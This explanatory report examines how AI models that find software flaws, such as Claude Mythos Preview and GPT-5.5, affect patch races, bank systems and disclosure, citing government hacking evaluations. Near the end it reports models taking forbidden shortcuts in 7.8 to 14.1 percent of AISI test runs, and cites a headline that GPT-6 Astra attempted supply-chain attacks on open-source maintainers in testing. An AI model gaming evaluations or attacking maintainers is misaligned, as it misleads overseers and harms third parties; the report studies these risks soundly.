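# How AI That Finds Software Flaws Changes the Risk to Banks and Ordinary Computer Systems

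## Software flaws, bank computers and the AI models that find flaws

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program or its setup that lets someone make a computer do what it should not, such as crash, give out private data or run a stranger's commands. Almost every large program has some. Finding the serious ones used to take rare skill and a lot of patience, and the shortage of people with both gave everyone else some protection. In 2026 AI models began to find serious flaws by the thousand in the operating systems, web browsers and shared code that banks, payment networks, hospitals, water companies and home computers depend on. Both people who repair software and people who break into it can use such models.

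### The life of a flaw

Ghost is a program for running websites, many of them personal blogs. A mistake in its code let any visitor read anything in a site's database without an account. According to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026), the flaw was present in every version from 3.24.0 to 6.19.0, so it lasted through three major version changes, apparently without anyone reporting it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that nearly every major video service uses. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 but was harmless until 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it and made it a vulnerability. Human reviewers and automated testing tools then missed it for sixteen years.

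Until February 2026 the Ghost flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. In some statistics, the term covers only flaws that attackers were already using on or before the day of disclosure. Anthropic, whose AI model Claude had found the flaw, reported it privately on 15 February to Ghost's maintainers, who look after its code. They replied the same day and released a patch on 16 February, according to Anthropic's public file on the case, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*.

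A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects a system only once somebody installs it. Ghost's maintainers could not do this for site owners, so each owner had to update to version 6.19.1.

To do that, owners had to know about the flaw. On 20 February it appeared as CVE-2026-26980 in the international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, where each entry (a "CVE") has its own identifier and usually a severity score. *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), explains that the score rises towards ten when a flaw is easy to use, needs no special access and could do severe damage. A score of nine or above counts as critical, and the Ghost flaw was in that range. Attackers read the list too. They can also compare the old code with the patched code to see what the maintainers changed, which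 is often a good start on an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability.

On 7 May, eighty days after the patch, the Chinese security laboratory Qianxin XLab found malicious code on a client's Ghost site. Its report, *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* (2026), lists 156 compromised domains by 10 May and more than 700 by 17 May. It also identifies at least two groups of attackers, who sometimes overwrote each other's work. Nearly half the victims were personal blogs or independent sites, though pages at Harvard and Oxford were also compromised. The laboratory wrote to the owners it could reach, but the vast majority never answered.

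The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can use a flaw on a given system, and it ends when the patch is installed. Each machine running the software therefore has its own window. For a Ghost site that updated on 16 February, the window closed that day, while for the 700 sites it was still open in May. Anthropic withheld its full technical account until 3 June, a sensible precaution that did not help in this case, since the attackers had evidently managed without it.

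Sometimes a flaw becomes public before owners have an update to install. In March 2026 a researcher at the security firm Theori, using an AI-assisted scanner, reported a nine-year-old flaw, nicknamed Copy Fail, in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Linux's developers committed a fix on 1 April, and the flaw became public on 29 April. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* notes that some major distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that organisations run) had not yet shipped the update. Nandi's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) reports that a working exploit was published with the disclosure. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

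People have long disagreed about how long someone who finds a flaw should wait before making it public, and AI has intensified the disagreement. The usual allowance is 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps that limit for flaws the company reports before the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, the company aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It will then generally wait another 30 days before publishing the full technical account. For flaws already under attack, the target is seven days. A short deadline makes sense if someone else with a similar model will soon find the same flaw, but it makes less sense to a volunteer maintainer with a backlog of reports. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source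 projects and knew of patches for only 629.

### What a bank's computers are made of

A blog is more or less one program on one server, while a bank runs many programs accumulated over decades, including some that nobody now at the bank wrote.

The core system sits at the bottom and keeps the ledger, which records each customer's balance, the day's deposits and withdrawals, and what each borrower owes. Many American institutions have cores up to forty years old, according to *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization*, a briefing from the Kansas City Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks. These cores run on mainframes and are written in outdated programming languages, and years of fixes and special adjustments have tangled their parts together. Replacing one outright while the bank keeps operating can take several years and cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

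A bank that does not want to do this can leave the old core in place and wrap a newer system around it. The phone app and website then connect to the new layer, which passes transactions to the old ledger. The bank also connects to Fedwire and CHIPS for large transfers, the automated clearinghouse for wages and bills, FedNow for instant payments, and SWIFT for cross-border messages between banks. Some of the bank's systems run in the cloud, on computers that another company owns. In one survey cited by the Kansas City Fed, more than 90 percent of retail banks used the cloud for something, but adoption for the core was low.

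Large banks tend to run and customise their own systems, while most small ones buy their core banking system as a service. *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers* (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024) reports that three firms dominate that market in the United States. Core suppliers also connect their client banks to the instant-payment networks. Each is a shared supplier, meaning a firm that many institutions depend on, so trouble there affects all its clients. In late 2023, a ransomware attack on a single cloud and continuity provider caused outages at about sixty American credit unions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note from the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) point out that financial institutions also share operating systems, open-source code and messaging networks. They worry most that the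 same weakness will turn up in many places at once.

How quickly a bank can patch a flaw depends heavily on which layer of its systems the flaw is in. A bank can often change its phone app quickly. It has to test a change near the ledger against everything that touches the ledger, and it may also need to take systems offline for a night or wait for a slot in a supplier's schedule. Some old software is no longer supported and will not get a patch, so the bank has to upgrade or find a workaround. In Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), bank insiders describe fixing flaws in days that they might once have left for weeks, and possibly taking systems down more often to do it.

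It is unclear whether the forty-year-old core system is the weak point. American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* notes that break-ins to mainframes and older core systems are rare, but warns that advanced models can read COBOL, the old language in which many of these systems are written. The many minor flaws may be the more immediate problem. Security teams normally fix the worst flaws first and leave the minor ones for later. Reuters' sources say that Anthropic's model is expert at chaining several low-risk weaknesses into one high-risk one. If they are right, scoring each flaw's severity separately is a poorer guide to which flaws can wait.

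Households have little of this work to do, because phones, laptops and browsers mostly fetch their own patches. When Claude found flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed them in version 148, and a typical user only had to restart the browser. Automatic updating is probably the best protection ordinary people have, and it requires no technical knowledge. It fails for devices whose makers have stopped supporting them and for programs that somebody set up once and forgot. Small firms have many of both and usually nobody whose job is to notice them. The Ghost bloggers who did not answer their email were in roughly the same position. Even a family that keeps its own devices updated still depends on the security of its bank's computers to protect its money.

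### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), rated the model above "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

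Two details in the technical post by Carlini and colleagues, about the skill and money required, explain the alarm better than the totals do. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs over the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. Those runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, along with several dozen other findings.

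Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which implies that other companies' models would gain it too. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was doing about as well in British government tests. Anthropic said it held Mythos Preview back because it had no safeguards good enough to block the dangerous uses while allowing the helpful ones. The company was describing its own product, so its claims call for some caution, but a senior bank regulator told Reuters that the model was as powerful as anticipated, and the maintainers of OpenBSD had a real flaw to patch.

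Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access for defensive work. Most of the launch partners were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, also joined, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access, and Reuters reported that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had it too. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits, the model cost $25 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes)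 and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of the company's best public model at the time.

Partners first asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later loosened these so that findings could be shared more widely, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. This matters to smaller banks because, Reuters reported, they lacked the money and computing power to use the model and were relying on larger banks to pass on what they learned.

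On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, adding power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not publish their names. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them. By then, Anthropic said, checking, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. In October it announced that members would move to a wider scheme that offers newer models than Mythos Preview and is open to security professionals who pass its vetting.

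### Risk to whom, and when

A model like this can have physical and political effects. Physical effects, as this report uses the term, are changes in what happens to people, money and working machines, such as a payment system stopping, a thief emptying an account or a hospital turning ambulances away. Political effects are changes in what governments do and in who holds power. These terms are not standard, and calling money physical is a stretch. The distinction matters because the two kinds of effect can occur at quite different times, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other.

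Cheap discovery of flaws could raise or lower the risk of physical harm, and the effect may differ between groups and over time. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can fix flaws before new code ships, but they concede that attackers might gain in the short term. Aldasoro and colleagues say the effect depends on who has access to the best models, who can afford to run them and what each side stands to gain.

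The Ghost flaw helps explain why a single answer is unlikely. An AI model found it and the maintainers fixed it within a day, which is about as well as the process can go. People who updated promptly were safer than before, but those who didn't were arguably worse off, because a flaw that had apparently gone unnoticed through three major versions was now on a public list. Attackers might eventually have found it with their own model, and then nobody would have had a patch. Whether the February discovery helped or harmed people who were slow to update depends on how likely that was and how soon it would have happened.

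## What cheaper discovery does to attackers and defenders in theory

The outcome of the Ghost case depended on who would have found the flaw first and how quickly each owner updated. Modeling that race with rates of discovery and updating helps us reason about flaws in general.

### Two races for one flaw

In a simple model, attackers and defenders search independently for the same serious, unnoticed flaw in a widely used program. Attackers would find it at a constant rate of *a* per year and defenders at a constant rate of *d*, where a rate of 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. The probability that attackers find it first is a/(a + d), their share of the combined rate. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses the same expression for the chance of a break-in, but it is about AI systems that people try to trick, not bank software.

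If the attackers come first, they have a zero-day, and the model counts that as a loss. If the defenders come first, they publish a patch, and this starts a second race. As IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes it, attackers can go after the old version as soon as the patch is public, while the people responsible for thousands or even millions of machines are still working through the update. Call the rate at which attackers build a working exploit *b*, and the rate at which a given user installs the patch *p*. The attackers win this race with probability b/(b + p). It only takes place if the defenders won the first one, which has probability d/(a + d), so the two get multiplied. The whole chance that attackers can use the flaw on that user's machine before the user fixes it is

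a/(a + d) + d/(a + d) × b/(b + p)

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. In the first row, attackers take ten years on average to find the flaw and defenders take two and a half. Attackers then need six months to build an exploit, and users take two months to install the patch. In the second row, AI lets attackers find the flaw twice as fast, defenders find it four times as fast, and attackers build the exploit six times as fast, while users install patches no faster than before. In the third row, users install patches four times as fast, in about two weeks.

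| Yearly rates (illustrative) | Attackers find it first | Defenders find it first, but the exploit beats the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, d = 0.4, b = 2, p = 6 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| a = 0.2, d = 1.6, b = 12, p = 6 | 11% | 59% | 70% |
| a = 0.2, d = 1.6, b = 12, p = 24 | 11% | 30% | 41% |

In this example, AI helped the defenders' searching more than the attackers', but the risk still rose. Better finding by defenders always lowers the total risk in this model, but never below b/(b + p), which is 67 percent in the second row. A user who installs at the old speed would face that risk even if defenders found every flaw first. The danger also arrives sooner, because the flaw stays hidden for an average of less than seven months in the second row, compared with two years in the first.

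Multiplying all four rates by the same number changes only the speed. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reports the same result for a fuller model, in which flaws arrive continually and wait in a queue for repair. When AI speeds up attack and defence fourfold, the long-run number of open flaws stays the same, but when it speeds up only attack, the number grows substantially. The worry is therefore that AI will speed up some rates more than others. Installation seems likely to be the hardest to speed up, because it depends on testing, maintenance slots and people who are slow to respond.

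Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, reached much the same conclusion before any of the current models existed. They fitted curves to published data on how long patches take to write and install and how long exploits take to build. For flaws that became public before there was a patch, the share of machines open to a working exploit peaked at 41 percent after 55 days (the match with the table is a coincidence) and was still 8.5 percent after a year. When they changed one factor at a time, writing patches instantly made little difference, but writing exploits instantly made exposure much worse. Cutting the installation delay to a fifth helped more than instant patch-writing, and it drastically shortened the exposure window even when exploits were instant.

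The two-race model assumes that a patch exists when the flaw becomes public, which was not true for some Linux users in the Copy Fail case. It can also overstate the risk because it counts what attackers could do, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that there are more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. But one attacker tends to attract more, so the model can understate the risk too. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) accounts for this by making the arrival rate of new attackers depend on how many are already active. A late patch can then lead to much more harm than the simple formula implies.

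The letter *d* also stands for a lot of labour. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the defenders' work into generating suspected flaws, checking them, showing that they matter, preparing a fix, and getting maintainers to review and ship it. AI has made the first step very cheap. If people still do the rest, the cost of an accepted fix can't fall below the cost of their time. It may even rise, because if only one report in five is genuine, people have to check five reports for each fix. A similar caution applies to *b*, since turning an input that crashes a program into a reliable exploit often takes much more work.

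Defenders can skip the second race by finding the flaw before the software ships, when there is no old version to attack. If they caught half of all flaws this way and the rest went as in the table's second row, the chance per flaw would fall from 70 to 35 percent, even if nobody installed updates any faster. Much of the long-run optimism about AI and security rests on this step, but it doesn't protect code that banks are already running.

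### One way in

Aldasoro and colleagues think the costs favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one route in. They argue that cheaper tools can therefore shift the balance towards attack even if both sides adopt them at the same pace. This is compatible with the queueing result, in which equal acceleration cancels out, because that result concerns the number of open flaws, while their argument depends on whether there is at least one.

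A bank can keep the risk from each flaw low and still be likely to have at least one that attackers can use. Suppose its internet-facing systems contain 50 flaws, and attackers have a 2 percent chance of being able to use any given one before the bank fixes it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is usable is 64 percent. Halving the risk of every flaw lowers that chance only to 39 percent, and lowering it to about 5 percent requires cutting the risk of every flaw to a twentieth of its original level.

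All of this assumes that one flaw is enough for an attack, but often an attacker needs several. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) explains that the Firefox browser runs each website in a sealed-off process, so an attacker has to combine a flaw in the code that draws the page with another in the barrier around that process. If an attack needs one flaw in each of three layers, and each flaw is independently available with a probability of 40 percent, the attack is possible only 6 percent of the time. The attacker also needs every step to succeed, which gives the defender three chances to notice. The asymmetry between attackers and defenders therefore depends partly on how a system is built. It is probably getting worse in layered systems too, if the bank insiders who told Reuters that Mythos Preview is expert at chaining small weaknesses are right.

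Repairs last, which gives defenders an advantage that the slogan about attackers needing only one way in leaves out. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) that attackers will never again be able to use the flaws Mozilla has fixed. He still expects the short term to be more dangerous, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one, and many systems are never patched.

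### When two people find the same flaw

An attacker with a zero-day often does best to wait. A government may want to keep one for a war, and a thief may want to keep one for a long weekend when a bank's staff are away. Jacob Gloudemans, in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published as *Another possible cyberequilibrium?*, argues that models like Mythos Preview make flaws easier to find but less valuable, because someone else will probably find and patch each one before the attacker is ready to use it. Hacking most targets might then no longer be worth the money.

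The arithmetic behind this is sound, but the result depends on how long secret flaws last. If a secret flaw lasts seven years on average and has a constant chance of coming to light, it has about a 75 percent chance of surviving a two-year wait. If the average is six months, the chance is about 2 percent. People studied how long secret flaws really last well before AI models could find them.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of zero-days for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The average exploit in it had a life expectancy of 6.9 years, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. About a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*. The model's simplest assumption,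 a constant rate, fits these figures fairly well, since with the same average it would put those points at 2.0 and 9.6 years. Outsiders found only about 5.7 percent of the stock in a given year. But an exploit seller named Brown told Motherboard, for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the average shelf life was nearer one year and the maximum three.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used defenders' records to measure how often two parties find the same flaw. It covered more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. Two different parties had reported 12.7 percent of them before the patch became public, with rates of 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android phones. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1 to 9 percent. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the repeat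 reports came within a month of the first. This clustering fits poorly with the two-race model, which assumes that each side searches independently. Presumably, people try the same new tools on the same code at the same time. The Heartbleed flaw, in a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other.

Neither count includes attackers who find the flaw and keep it secret, which is the case that matters most. Lawfare makes this criticism of the RAND figures, and it also applies to bug reports. Both counts come from a period when people did most of the searching, so they are better used as a starting point than as an estimate for 2026.

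There are good reasons to expect more overlap now between the flaws attackers and defenders find. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, the security researcher Timothée Chauvin describes earlier searching as sparse sampling, in which each side examined a small part of a huge amount of code, so they rarely found the same flaws. AI makes dense sampling possible. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds 5 percent, attackers have 50, of which defenders know only two or three, leaving about 48 to use. If each side finds 95 percent, attackers again have about 48 left, but if each finds half, they have 250. On these invented numbers, defenders are much worse off partway through the shift from sparse to dense sampling, which fits with Chauvin's expectation of a rough 2026 and 2027 before defenders benefit. This period would be less bad if both sides used the same model and so tended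 to find the same flaws. Chauvin thinks this likely, though it is an intuition and not a measurement.

Two things weaken the stockpile argument even if overlap rises a lot. First, an attacker can use a flaw immediately instead of storing it. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) expects states to use new flaws straight away to plant hidden code for later. Patching the flaw afterwards doesn't remove that code. Second, many crimes don't have to be timed for a particular moment. Gloudemans concedes this about ransomware and data theft but considers them fairly minor overall. That may be true for national defence, but it is much less convincing for a bank or its customers.

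Majumdar and Chavan's model gives a rough test of when attackers would give up. The attacker sees how good the defence is, then decides how much to spend on searching for flaws. The attacker does best to spend nothing once the defenders' rate of finding flaws, multiplied by their rate of repair after a break-in, reaches a threshold. That threshold is the value of access to the attacker, multiplied by the productivity of each unit of search and divided by the unit's cost. So faster defence can deter attackers, as Gloudemans hopes, but if AI makes search ten times cheaper for the attacker, the defenders' product has to be ten times higher as well. Defenders could achieve this by finding flaws five times faster and repairing twice as fast, though they may reasonably decide that this costs too much. Below the threshold, better discovery by defenders can at first make attackers search harder,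 though their chance of success still falls.

Attackers would have plenty of flaws to exploit even without zero-days. The Council on Foreign Relations piece notes that mature military and intelligence hackers still mostly use known exploits, so they depend more on targets being slow to patch than on finding new flaws first.

### Whether the flaws run out

After fixing 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that finding all of them is becoming possible. It argues that attackers used to benefit from the gap between what automated tools could find and what an expert could find with months of effort. Mozilla says the model has closed that gap because it found every category of flaw that people can find. The model also found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests there isn't a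 further set of stranger flaws for the next model to find.

Any fixed system has a finite number of flaws, but most software keeps changing. Majumdar and Chavan prove a result for each case. Suppose the set of possible attacks is finite, each remaining attack has some minimum chance of being discovered in every round of testing, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. Then defenders eventually block all the attacks. If the set keeps growing, defenders eventually block any particular attack, but there may always be another one still open.

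Even if the number of flaws is finite, finding them all can take a long time. Suppose 100 flaws remain and each test hits one of them at random, including ones already fixed. Finding them all takes 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) tests on average, or about 519, and the last flaw alone takes 100 of those. If the flaws fall into ten equal families and one repair clears a whole family, the average falls to about 29. When flaws share an underlying mistake, fixing that mistake is worth far more than fixing only the reported flaw.

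Whether searchers run out of flaws to find seems to depend on who is searching. Lohn and Jackson describe the rate of new finds as falling over time *t* in proportion to 1/t^α. If α is above 1, the searcher eventually runs out, and if it is below 1, the finds slow down but keep coming. For simple fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it breaks, α was between 2 and 4, and their finds stopped within months. For a crowd of people competing for bug bounties, it was about 0.4, so they would still be finding flaws ten years later. An AI model that reasons about code like a person might behave like the crowd, only faster. Lohn and Jackson warned that very creative searchers could even be counterproductive, because they would continually give defenders more to manage.

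Chauvin is more hopeful. He guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. He reasons that most severe flaws are easy to see once someone reads the right part of the code, and that nobody had read most of this code before. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws there. A shrinking supply of flaws should also cause the rate of fixes to fall. An older study, *Software Security Economics*, looked for such a decline in three software systems and found no evidence of it, but the searchers in that period were much slower. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the recent surge in fixes will last, which is probably right until a few more models have reviewed the same code.

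New code complicates this because it brings new flaws. If developers add 100 flaws a year and each is discovered at the combined rate in the table's first row, 0.5 a year, about 200 are unknown to everyone at any time. At the second row's rate of 1.8, the number falls to about 56, but it returns to 200 if developers, now also using AI, write 3.6 times as many flaws. Mozilla similarly warns in a footnote that AI-written code may outgrow human understanding and that complexity could rise faster than the ability to find mistakes. A bank's slowly changing core ledger could in principle become free of flaws if the bank can install the fixes, but a phone app that changes every fortnight will keep needing inspection.

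### The protection of being obscure

Criminals have mostly left obscure software alone, even when it had many flaws, because attacking it wasn't worth the effort. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. That cost is largely fixed. A program with 10,000 users may be easier to break than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times easier, so attackers chose the popular one.

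As a hypothetical example, if an exploit costs $50,000 and each victim yields $5, an attacker needs 10,000 victims to break even. If the cost drops to $500, the attacker needs only 100, so little-used programs can become worth attacking. There are a great many of these programs, and honest researchers have mostly ignored them because finding flaws in them brings little money or recognition.

To test the idea, the 2025 study gave an AI model the code of 200 extensions for the Chrome browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. People checked every report and confirmed 19, three of them of high severity. The run cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed flaw, excluding labor. One extension took its instructions from a web address whose registration had lapsed, so a stranger could have bought the address and changed what users saw on other sites, such as their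 bank's. The researchers wrote to the developers of all the extensions with confirmed flaws, and one replied.

The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not yet confirm its own findings by building exploits, and such attacks were still too expensive to be worthwhile, according to the study. Both limits date from early 2025. Models now build exploits for much harder targets, and a complete attack run with a cheap model can cost less than $100.

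Failed attempts don't protect small targets much either. An attacker who fails nine times in ten can make ten times as many attempts, as long as each is cheap. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents generally. Chauvin adds that many small targets were already worth more than they cost to attack. Criminals were short of skilled labour and used it on the best targets, so when labour stops being scarce they can attack the smaller ones too. Lewis expects criminals and countries that previously lacked the skills to gain the most, since the leading cyber powers were already getting into most places they wanted to.

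Defenders can run the same $14 search, and that may well be enough for a program with an attentive owner. But obscure programs tend to be neglected. Even a large bank buys from obscure firms, and Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to enter through a barely maintained component and move from there into more sensitive systems.

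## What AI models have done in controlled hacking tests

Researchers can measure some of the abilities that drive these races by having AI models attack test systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this since 2023, and American officials, universities and security firms also run such tests. By December 2026, the best model could break into a carefully designed simulated company network on every attempt, without human help. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is hard to apply to a bank.

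### Planted flaws

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag task. The tester plants a flaw in a small system and hides a token behind it, and the model passes if it retrieves the token. AISI has about 95 of these tasks, covering skills such as attacking websites, working out what a program does without its source code, and cryptography. It sorts them into four levels of difficulty. The lowest suits a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the highest suits someone with at least ten years' experience in the field.

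Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. Aldasoro and colleagues give 68.6 percent for the same model and level. Their number matches the one in AISI's comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4 percent, at the end of April, about two weeks after the first report. A repeat of the test or a small change to the task list could explain the difference between the two Mythos Preview results. AISI averages five attempts per task, and the expert level has at most about three dozen tasks, so the 4.4-point difference amounts to no more than about eight attempts. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.8 points is smaller still, so it seems best to treat the two models as level.

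The models are also fast. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

AISI uses the tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving. It works out how long each task takes a human expert, by timing people on more than a third of the tasks and asking experts to estimate the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model would complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that rate the length grows nearly sixfold a year, instead of just under threefold. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model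 is left out. METR, a research non-profit, estimates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded this trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its day at hacking, and six tasks is a very small sample. AISI does not know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so this set of tasks is no longer hard enough to show differences between the best models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the same problem with other tests, which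 lasted only months although their designers had expected them to stay hard for years.

### Whole networks

A real break-in involves many steps on many machines, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to complete the whole attack. To test this, AISI built a cyber range, or simulated network, called The Last Ones. It imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. An attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over entirely, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from the internet.

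Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. GPT-5.5 soon completed the attack too, in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's April results and 3 of 10 in its May results. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a model's abilities can change while its name stays the same.

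AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but this was only weak evidence that industrial systems are hard for AI, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

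A failed attempt doesn't always mean that a model lacks the skill. AISI stops each attempt on a range after 100 million tokens, but success was still rising with the token budget at that limit. No model has completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Forbidden shortcuts can also inflate a model's score if nobody catches them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that models took such shortcuts in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of the test runs that AISI examined.

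AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could, by itself, attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. A dental practice or a small manufacturer fits that description much better than a large bank like JPMorganChase does.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures almost exactly what attackers have to do in the second race, once a patch is public. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test measures progress with 16 markers, from a simple crash to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the machine run any command.

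The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the test and a set of capture-the-flag tasks on several models for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model | ExploitBench (percentage of markers reached) | Capture-the-flag tasks (percentage solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
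| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview at the capture-the-flag tasks but much worse at building exploits. Whether two models are equally good at hacking therefore depends on the test, and the exploit results are probably more relevant to people who are slow to install patches.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a perfect ExploitBench score for GPT-6 Astra. The score isn't directly comparable with CAISI's figures because it combines the best results from five attempts at each flaw, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out. The flaws were also old enough that the model might have read about them in training, so OpenAI tested it on 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution on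 these far more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. The results on the newer flaws are more worrying for banks because this test comes closest to conditions in the first weeks after a patch appears.

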